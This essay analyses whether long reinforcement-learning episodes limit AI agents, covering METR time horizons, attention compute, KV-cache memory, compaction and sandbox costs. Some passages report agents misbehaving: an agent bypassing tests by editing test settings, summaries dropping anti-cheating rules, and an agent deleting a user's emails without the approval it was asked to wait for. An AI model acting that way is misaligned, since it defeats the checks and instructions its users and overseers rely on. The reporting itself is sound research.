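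### The model's own judgement of its progress

How hard a long task is to learn depends partly on how well the agent judges its own unfinished work, how well it chooses what to try next, and how much training can still change the model after pretraining. Training can improve each of these separately. An agent that is good at the first two may learn a long task from much less feedback than its length suggests.

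AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, had a hand-written search procedure and a value model that scored each position. A language model usually works without either, but pretraining on code and mathematics lets it check its work as it goes, for example by detecting that a step in a proof doesn't follow or that a program won't compile. When an episode succeeds, the update reinforces the useful checks along with everything else the model did, so the final reward only has to correct judgement that the model already has.

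Good judgement can make episodes more informative, although it doesn't raise the one-bit limit in Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative or change how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task in 11% of attempts, and in a group of eight attempts there is a 40% chance that all fail and the model learns nothing. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each stage succeeds 90% of the time and the whole task 35% of the time. The chance that all eight attempts fail drops to 3%, and the average information per episode rises from 0.49 to 0.93 bits. Repairs use extra tokens, but far fewer than starting again.

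The example assumes that the model can detect half of its mistakes. That is reasonable for software, where the agent can run a test at any point. It is much less certain for choosing a research direction or planning a long book, where there is no quick check and a bad decision may not show for months. Task length alone would then be a poor guide to training cost, because a week of programming with good tests could be easier to learn than a day's work whose quality is hard to judge.

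### Lambert's two bottlenecks

In mid-2025, Nathan Lambert set out the optimistic case in Interconnects, predicting that two obstacles to training on very long episodes would be overcome. The first was credit assignment from a single reward at the end of millions of tokens. The second was policy lag, the number of updates a model has had since it generated the data it is now training on. This lag grows when developers update the model without waiting for the slowest episodes to finish.

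Lambert had a precedent for the first prediction. Researchers had once expected that models would need a reward for each step of a mathematical solution, but rewarding only correct final answers worked better. Mathematical solutions at the time were tens of thousands of tokens long, though, and Lambert wondered whether the simpler methods would work at all on much longer tasks. A longer episode also gives the model more chances to find ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The prediction about policy lag is better supported, because the lag is largely an engineering problem and developers can measure how much of it a method tolerates. Solving it would save time but would not reduce the number of tokens.

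Lambert was slightly pessimistic about training on the longest tasks, because hard problems tend to need many attempts, which becomes difficult when each attempt takes days. He also doubted that existing agents had learned by training on such tasks. OpenAI said that it trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on browsing and programming tasks with the methods behind o1. Lambert inferred that this training had made the model reliable at the parts of a long job, and that prompting and extra running time let it complete the whole job.

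If he was right, developers had extended what agents could do without paying for full-length training, which is a reason for optimism about long tasks despite his pessimism about long episodes. But his evidence was a short passage in a launch announcement, which isn't enough to establish how far the approach extends.

### The points in dispute

Both sides accept that a pass-or-fail reward carries less information per token as episodes lengthen. They disagree about how much that matters, and most of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments or company records could answer:

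- How fast does the cost of one training attempt rise as tasks lengthen, once falling prices and better algorithms are taken into account? The answer needs figures for the models that developers are actually training, since prices for matching last year's models include savings that a leading developer can't use.
- How much elapsed time do long episodes add, and how much policy lag can training tolerate?
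- Does a task of twice the length take more episodes to learn when the model starts with the same success rate on both?
- Can a single reward at the end teach a model which of thousands of actions mattered? If not, developers need intermediate rewards or value models that stay accurate over long episodes.
- For the same computation, does training on short tasks, or on the separate parts of a long one, improve full-length performance as much as training on complete long tasks? Goedecke's account of persistence and Lambert's account of Deep Research both depend on a large carry-over.
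- Can developers learn from the long tasks that agents perform for customers, where the work has value whether or not it improves the model?
- Does the growth of METR's time horizon slow once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute? *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

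## How long training episodes have become, and whether task length has kept growing

If long episodes are limiting agents' progress, the growth in task length should slow as training episodes get longer. METR tracks task length, but episode length is harder to track because the figures are scattered through technical papers that count different things.

### Reported episode lengths

A reported episode length may be an average or a limit, and it may count only the text the model wrote or also the text it read. Some papers report lengths from tests, which may differ from those in training.

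Two reports from 2026 show how far the limits have moved. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. They allowed it up to 75 tool turns and a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of 128,000 tokens. They believed no earlier study had trained such agents at either length. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with a context of about a million tokens, eight times its predecessor's, meant to hold an agent's entire history. Actual episodes may be much shorter than this capacity, or longer if the agent summarises its history and carries on.

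| Date | System | Reported length | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Chatbots trained on human preferences | About 500 tokens | Typical output in training |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 500 tokens, rising to 9,000 | Average output in training |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 12,000 tokens | Average output on a mathematics test |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update | About 23,000 tokens | Average output on a mathematics test |
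| 2025 | Two projects in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* | About 9,000 and 5,000 tokens | Average output in training, under limits of 24,000 and 16,000 |
| 2025 | Software agent cited by Zhang | About 64 turns and 131,000 tokens | Averages; the tokens probably include what the agent read |
| 2026 | *FC-SWE* software agent | About 60 turns and 17,800 tokens | Averages for baseline runs, output only, with a 30-minute limit |
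| 2026 | *Ring-Zero* | 16,000 tokens, raised to 32,000 | Output limit in training |
| July 2026 | Solar Open 2 | About 1 million tokens | Context capacity |
| October 2026 | *Long-MDR* research agent | 75 turns and 128,000 tokens | Training limits; the tokens include what the agent read |

Episode length grew most when developers moved from training models to answer questions to training them to use tools. Zhang puts a typical agent episode at 10 to more than 100 turns, and the longer ones at more than 500,000 tokens, though much of that is probably text the agent reads rather than writes. The *FC-SWE* agent wrote about as much per attempt as DeepSeek-R1 and its update did on a single competition problem.

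Since that jump, the number of turns per agent episode in the table has hardly grown. Two software agents averaged 64 and 60 turns, and the research agent of October 2026 could take at most 75. The comparison is rough because the agents did different work and the figure of 75 is a limit, not an average.

Raising the turn limit alone did not help Tai and colleagues much. When they allowed 75 turns from the start, early test results were about the same as in a run with 25 turns, and later results got worse. They concluded that a weak model mostly uses extra turns to prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Their model had 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might use the extra turns better.

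### What the leading companies disclose

Published projects are a poor guide to how long training episodes are at the leading companies. On VisBrowse, one of the six benchmarks in *Long-MDR*, the trained agent scored 49.6, while GPT-5.5 scored 66.3 when run as an agent. A company with a more capable model and far more hardware can run longer attempts and learn more from them.

Those companies have commercial reasons to keep the details private. OpenAI did not publish the episode lengths behind its reasoning charts. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept a right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions covered "confidential information that could accelerate other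 AI developers". Details of how a company trains its agents could also count as such information.

Outsiders therefore have to infer episode lengths. In mid-2025, Lambert estimated a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training. Episode length can also be estimated from agent speed. If agents work five times faster than people, which fits METR's "several times", a task that takes a person an hour takes an agent 12 minutes, and a 27-hour task takes it about 5.4 hours. A company that trained on complete tasks at the limit of its models' ability would have gone from 12-minute episodes in March 2025 to episodes of more than five hours in November 2026. This calculation doesn't show whether any company trains that way.

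### METR's measurements

METR runs each agent six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a skilled person needs, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

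An agent with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

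The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by the end of that year, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

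These estimates are uncertain and do not all use the same tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because most of the tasks were too easy for it. The January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It later warned that any result above 16 hours on this suite was unreliable, so the November figure needed new tasks.

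The rate of growth is better established than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but that error would shift all the models together and would not change the trend. A bias in who took which tasks could still distort the trend. If METR's more skilled contractors tended to take the harder tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the published data cannot show whether this happened.

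Equal percentage increases in the time horizon are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth since March 2025 took place above 30 minutes, so this easier range cannot explain it.

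A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style projections with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the projected task length was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

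The size of that gap depends partly on the projection, which Naam derived from an index of many benchmarks. The projection was probably too high, because its 26.7 hours at 80% reliability is about as long as the 27 hours METR later measured at 50%, and agents manage shorter tasks at 80% than at 50%. Even a much smaller gap would matter, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. METR's trend may reflect how fast agents improve on the tasks that are easiest to train, and progress on other tasks may be slower. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

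### Whether episodes have kept pace

The longest time horizon rose from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about a 47-fold increase over those 20 months. Published agent episodes did not grow nearly as much by either measure. The software agents' episodes did not grow in number of turns, and even the turn limit in *Long-MDR* is at most a quarter above their averages. DeepSeek-R1's output on a mathematics test nearly doubled in four months, which would match METR's trend, but two models from the first half of 2025 are not enough to establish a rate.

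In published research, episodes have not lengthened in step with tasks. They may have done so inside the leading companies, whose models set METR's record. Because we don't know whether they did, we can infer less from the trend about a cap. If training episodes had grown 27-fold and progress had stayed fast, that would be strong evidence that developers can afford long episodes. If episodes had hardly grown, something else would have driven the progress, and Ord's argument about the poor return on long episodes could still be correct. METR's results rule out a cap that had already stopped progress on day-long software tasks, but rising costs could still start to matter for tasks that take a week or a month.

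### Checking the predicted slowdown

The early 2026 post predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, from doubling about every 3.5 months to the older pace of doubling every seven. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is almost the same as the faster pace, so the trend had not slowed by November 2026.

The individual results are less clear. Opus 4.5 reached five hours in late 2025. From there, the older pace would lead to about 16 hours a year later, and the faster one to about 50. The measured 27 hours is roughly midway between them on a logarithmic scale. But the five-hour and 27-hour results come from different sets of tasks, so the fitted trend deserves more weight.

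In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to her original median, but the new tasks were harder, and Opus 4.6 might have scored lower on them too.

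A recent slowdown would also be hard to see. If the doubling time had lengthened from 3.6 to 7 months at the start of July 2026, the time horizon by METR's November report would have been about a third lower than on the faster trend. That difference is much smaller than the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. A slowdown beginning in January would have left a gap of about a factor of 2.7, which should be easier to detect. The evidence therefore counts against an early slowdown, but the part of the prediction about 2027 remains open.

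### A model linking time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a simple model of why the trend had been so steady. It has two equations:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon and $C$ is the compute used for training. $A$ measures how good the algorithms are. Doubling $A$ has the same result as doubling $C$, so $AC$ is "effective" compute. $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

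Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experimental compute grows steadily, that rate settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Algorithms then improve at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of the research budget, the growth rates are related by

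$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here $g$ is a growth rate, and $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Both the time horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, which implies that $\gamma$ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. But most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the trend levelled off somewhat at the top. Adjusting for how efficiently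 each model had used its training compute raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues considered the evidence consistent with their model but not decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. This delayed the projected arrival of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. Kinniment and colleagues' rate would bring them much sooner. Task length would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or by about the middle of 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

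The model does not include episode length, but episode length would affect $\gamma$. If the compute needed to reach a time horizon grows as the $k$th power of that horizon, then $\gamma$ equals $1/k$. In the two cases considered earlier, $k$ is 1 if only the compute per attempt rises with task length, and 2 if the number of attempts has to rise as well. The argument for a slowdown is that $k$ will rise as long training attempts come to use most of the compute. The paper's main forecast keeps $\gamma$ constant, though it also checks forecasts in which $\gamma$ falls as compute grows.

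The time horizon has recently grown faster than the model predicts. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate through 2025. If that pattern held, Epoch AI's figures for spending growth, 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, would suggest a similar rise in the time horizon. Tenfold growth in the time horizon in a year is 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Some of the difference arises because a dollar buys more computation each year, but the rest needs another explanation.

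### Why growth has been so fast

One explanation is that reinforcement learning started from a very small base. If its share of training compute rose from 1% to 50% over two years while the total grew 3.5-fold a year, reinforcement learning compute would have grown about 600-fold, or 25-fold a year. Once the share stopped rising, the time horizon would not fall back, but its growth would slow to roughly the older rate. The predicted slowdown was based on this reasoning. METR's latest trend makes the explanation somewhat less likely, unless the share was still rising through 2026.

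Better methods could also produce fast growth, and could keep doing so after that share stops rising. AI may now be speeding up the search for them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup. If this is right, the Whitfill model omits an important input, because it assumes that algorithmic progress is limited by compute and not by research labour. But Anthropic's redactions make METR's estimate hard for outsiders to check.

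Using more computation per attempt at test time could also explain part of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models, but they arrived alongside heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of test-time computation, so the timing cannot separate the causes.

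The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they have less opportunity to benefit from long runs. The result is consistent with the idea that test-time computation drove much of the progress on the other measures, and with Epoch's suggestion that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. However, the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change.

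The most useful evidence would come from successive models from one company, built after reinforcement learning had reached a stable share of its compute. METR could test them on the same tasks with the same token limit per attempt. If task length went back to doubling every seven months, that would support the low-base explanation. If it kept doubling every three or four months, better methods would be the more likely cause. If it grew fast only when newer models could use more tokens, the main cause would be test-time computation. The company would also need to disclose how long its training episodes were, since fast growth could mean either that it had made long episodes affordable or that its models had learned long tasks from short ones.

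## Computation and memory in one long episode

The computation per token rises over the course of an episode, so a standard language model can need about 1,000 times as many operations to generate an episode 100 times as long. A longer episode also uses more memory, so a server can run fewer episodes at once.

### Why later tokens cost more

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Multiplying a token by the model's weights takes about two operations per weight, however long the history is. Attention, the step that draws in information from earlier tokens, takes more work as the history grows. In each layer, the model compares the new token with all $t$ tokens before it and then takes a weighted average of their contents. If the model represents each token by $d$ numbers (its width), the comparison and the averaging take about $2dt$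 operations each. Across $n$ layers that makes $4ndt$ for one token. Adding this up over an episode of $T$ tokens gives

$$C(T)\approx 2NT+2ndT^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, not the number of episodes. The formula applies to a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Such a model has about $12nd^2$ weights, so the two terms are equal when $T=12d$.

In an illustrative model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and about 64 billion weights, attention requires as much computation as the weights do when an episode reaches about 98,000 tokens. The software agent episodes that Zhang cites are longer than that, at about 131,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and attention accounts for less than a tenth of it. At a million tokens, the total is about 1,000 times as large, at 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and attention accounts for more than 90% of it.

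Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights. Using fewer weights per token reduces the first term but not the second, quadratic term, so with ordinary attention the quadratic term would become the larger of the two at a shorter length.

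### Memory, batch size and speed

A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, the vectors that attention compares and averages, in a KV cache. This avoids recomputing the whole history for every new token. If each of the illustrative model's 80 layers has 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values), with 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, to the cache. The first 2 counts the key and the value.

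A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory. The model's weights take up about 129 GB of it, which leaves roughly 510 GB for caches.

| Tokens in episode | Operations for weights | Operations for attention | KV cache at the end | Full-length caches that fit on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 GB | 155 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 33 GB | 15 |
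| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 330 GB | 1 |

The smaller batch also makes generation less efficient. To produce a token, the GPUs must read the weights and the cache from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. All the episodes in a batch share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache. With 155 episodes at 10,000 tokens, the server reads about 4 GB for each new token. With one episode at a million tokens, it reads about 460 GB, roughly 110 times as much, although the arithmetic per token grows only about 18-fold.

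In newer models, the cost per token rises less than this as the context grows. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of generating a token on rented H100s with context windows of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens. The longer window cost 3.6 times as much per token for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The same calculation for the illustrative model gives about 16 times. The difference probably comes mostly from newer designs that store less for each token.

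Training episodes start small and grow at the same time, so a server with enough memory for all of them at first can run out partway through. The system then shrinks the batch or pauses some episodes, and may later have to recompute their histories (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *WAR*). DeepSeek saves the caches of paused episodes and logs every token, so that they can resume where they stopped. Restarting them from the beginning would bias the training, because short episodes are more likely to finish before an interruption.

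### Reusing the history between turns

Prefix caching keeps the keys and values from the previous turn, so when the agent's history is sent again, the model processes only the new text at the end. Suppose an episode reaches a million tokens in 100 turns of 10,000 tokens each. Without prefix caching, the model would process 50.5 million tokens instead of one million and perform about 35 times as many operations. With caching, the resent history included in SWE-Marathon's token counts takes far less computation than the same number of new tokens would.

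But the next turn has to run on a machine that holds the cache. Xu and colleagues built a scheduler that accounts for the cache's location, the load on each machine and the expected number of turns. When they generated training episodes with a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s, the scheduler raised throughput by up to 1.6 times under heavy load. The cache also has to be stored while the agent waits for a tool. DeepSeek moves much of it to disk, which frees GPU memory but requires disk space and fast transfers.

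### What the training pass adds

After an episode ends, the update runs the model over its tokens again (the forward pass), then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so generation and training take about four times $C(T)$ in total, or nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a million-token episode. Training can process many tokens in parallel, so it uses GPUs more efficiently than generation does.

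Training needs more memory, though, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer. Even if the illustrative model kept only the input to each layer, it would store 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for a million tokens, which is four times the size of the KV cache. Developers save memory by discarding some results and recomputing them later, which can add as much computation as another forward pass. DeepSeek also divides a single long sequence among several GPUs, which then have to exchange keys and values.

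### Models that do less attention

Developers have changed attention to reduce the computation and memory that long histories require. In sliding-window attention, a layer uses only the most recent tokens. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running state of fixed size. Most models that use either method keep full attention in some layers. According to Belcak and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B mixes full-attention layers with sliding-window layers that cover 1,024 tokens, and Qwen 3.6 27B uses linear attention in three layers out of four. MiniMax M2.7 uses full attention in every layer.

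If the illustrative model kept full attention in only a quarter of its layers, its cache at a million tokens would shrink to about 80 GB. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million would multiply the number of operations by about 350 instead of 1,000. The operation count would still have a quadratic term, but that term would not exceed the number of operations involving the weights until about 390,000 tokens.

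Sparse attention goes further by selecting which parts of the history to use. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 compress every four tokens into one cache entry, and a small scoring step then picks the 512 or 1,024 entries most relevant to the new token. Other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. Every layer can also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% of the size that the illustrative model's layout would need, which would reduce 330 GB to about 7 GB.

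DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model whose layers share cache entries and store them at lower precision. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than 1 GB for a million tokens. Generating a token takes only a quarter more operations with a million tokens of context than with 4,000 (counting each low-precision operation as less than a full one). The model uses 8 billion weights when it reads text and 16 billion when it writes, which suits agents that mostly read files and tool results.

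For this model, an episode 100 times as long takes little more than 100 times the operations. DeepSeek says that storing and moving caches has become a more prominent bottleneck as computation has become cheaper. The compression does not seem to have reduced the model's ability much, since V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash overall. But the new model is also about twice as large and was trained on different data, which could hide a loss from the compression.

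### Compaction

A developer can also limit the length of the history with compaction. The agent works until its context is nearly full and then writes a summary of its progress. It continues in a fresh context that contains this summary, the original instructions (or a summary of them) and often the last few turns. The agent can repeat this many times in one episode.

If an episode of $T$ tokens consists of segments of $S$ tokens each, the cost becomes

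$$C\approx 2NT+2ndST$$

when the summaries are short. For a fixed segment length, the cost now rises in proportion to $T$. Ten segments of 100,000 tokens take the illustrative model about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for one context of a million tokens. That is between a fifth and a sixth as much. The cache never exceeds 33 GB, so the server can run 15 episodes at once instead of one. The training pass saves just as much, because it can process each segment as a separate sequence.

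Shorter segments save more computation, but with diminishing returns. Segments of 32,000 tokens would take about an eighth as much computation as the single context. No segment length could reduce it below about an eleventh, because every token still has to pass through the weights.

Compaction also lets an agent work past the limit of its context window. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by two founders of the company General Reasoning, Taylor and Taylor (2026) compare windows of a million tokens with the years of work behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They put that work at tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, as an illustration rather than a measurement, which is far more than any current window holds.

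### Training a model to summarise

The quality of the summaries has a large effect on the success rate. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model working on SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. The paper therefore trained one model both to work on the tasks and to write the summaries. Its method treats the words of a summary as actions, and the final reward for the task applies to them too. If a summary leaves out a file path that the agent needs next, the attempt is more likely to fail, and the update makes similar summaries less likely.

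When an episode is split into segments, a simple implementation would give every segment the final reward at its own end, as if success had come immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues instead reduce the credit for earlier segments according to how many tokens came later. They also average the update over tokens, so that an episode with more summaries doesn't count for more. With compaction, the full method raised the success rate of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, from 59.8% to 66.4%. Without averaging over tokens, the model reached only 60.0%. The developers of GLM-5.2 used the method to train that model.

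The trained model also did better than one trained and tested with a single context of 160,000 tokens, which scored 64.0%. The comparison gives compaction an advantage, because its four segments of 80,000 tokens allow up to twice as much work in total.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) made a more even comparison by giving a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, either a full context of 128,000 tokens or up to four segments of 32,000 each. BrowseComp-Plus tests how well a model does research by searching a collection of documents.

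| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, full context | BrowseComp-Plus, compaction | SWE-bench Verified, full context | SWE-bench Verified, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 40.7% | 49.8% | 45.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 58.2% | 55.5% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | – | 62.8% | – | 51.1% |

With the task reward alone, GRPO reduced the loss from compaction on search tasks but increased it on software tasks. RECAP adds a more direct measure of a summary's quality, which is how much it changes what the agent does next. For a summary $m$, the measure is

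$$D(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde h,s_j)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,s_j)\big)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the full history, $\tilde h$ is the compacted one, and $s_j$ is everything after the summary up to the $j$th token the agent writes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they match. Summaries with a lower $D(m)$ earn a higher reward. The method also trains the agent to act after a summary as it would have acted with the full history. This needs no extra episodes, because the model only has to score tokens it has already generated.

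With RECAP, using a quarter of the context length lowered this model's score by 1.0 point on search tasks, which is within the variation between test runs, and by 4.4 points on programming tasks.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, did not use summaries. Their search agent kept all its reasoning and tool calls but only the last five tool results. With a context of 128,000 tokens and no trimming, the reward stayed flat during training. It rose steadily once they removed the older results. Old search results appear to have distracted the model as well as taking up space.

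### What summaries leave out

A summary cannot keep everything that might matter later. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later decision depends on the difference between them, the summary alone is not enough to make it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that only the compacted version is carried forward, so the discarded information doesn't reach the model in later steps. An agent can still recover some of that information if it is stored in files the agent can reopen.

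That may be why compaction often does little harm to benchmark scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on long programming and research tasks, with compaction triggered at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark when compaction came earliest. The experiments covered only a few tasks from each benchmark. Belcak and colleagues also found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy with short contexts across a broad range of tasks.

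Summaries are more likely to omit instructions about how to do the work than requirements for what to build. One of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet use. The first summary left out about one of the three on average, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for what to build but about 36% of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

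An agent may behave differently once compaction drops an instruction. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval. The agent complied until compaction, then deleted emails without approval in 30% of sessions. Salle and colleagues found no link between compaction and cheating in their runs, where cheating began before the first summary.

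Training summaries on the task reward will not necessarily stop them from dropping rules. If the grader checks only the finished program, a summary that drops a rule about how to write it gets the same reward as one that keeps the rule. It may get a higher reward if breaking the rule makes the task easier. The developer would have to include the rules in the grading, or copy the original instructions into every new context, as Jiang and colleagues do.

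### What remains is linear growth

With efficient attention or compaction, doubling the length of an episode roughly doubles the compute it needs instead of quadrupling it. The exponent $k$ in the earlier relation between compute and time horizon then stays near 1 if longer tasks need no more episodes and tokens grow in proportion to task length. With full attention over one very long context, $k$ would approach 2 even without extra episodes. The quadratic term is therefore a weak reason to expect a slowdown, because developers can already remove most of it.

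A model must still process every token in an episode. Developers can lower the cost per token with smaller models or better hardware, and they may be able to train on shorter lengths than the model will handle in use. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on lengths of 16,000 tokens, and its performance kept improving as it used up to 512,000. But if training requires full-length episodes, the compute becomes very large even when it grows only linearly with length. Suppose a project takes 10 billion tokens, the low end of Taylor and Taylor's illustration. If the illustrative model processed them in segments of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 10²² operations to generate one episode and learn from it. A single update on 512 such episodes would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

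## The cost of running environments and grading results

An agent in training needs a computer to work on and a grader to score the result. For ordinary programming tasks, renting that computer can add as little as 2% to 4% to the cost of the GPUs. But running the environment can cost more than running the model when each action starts a long computation. Grading becomes expensive when it requires a training run or a human expert.

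### What runs beside the model

A coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that holds the project, its software libraries and services such as a database. Each episode usually gets its own sandbox, because agents that edit files and leave programs running would otherwise interfere with one another. Search agents can share a container, as *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) explains.

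*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for creating these sandboxes. When the agent stops, the system copies the agent's code changes into a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there. It leaves out changes to the test settings, because an earlier agent had bypassed the tests by changing them.

| Cost | How it grows with episode length | Does it continue while the model generates text? |
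|---|---|---|
| Reserved processors and memory | With the hours the sandbox stays open | Yes |
| Files and background services | With those hours, and with the files the agent adds | Yes |
| Tool calls | With the number of calls and the time each takes | No |
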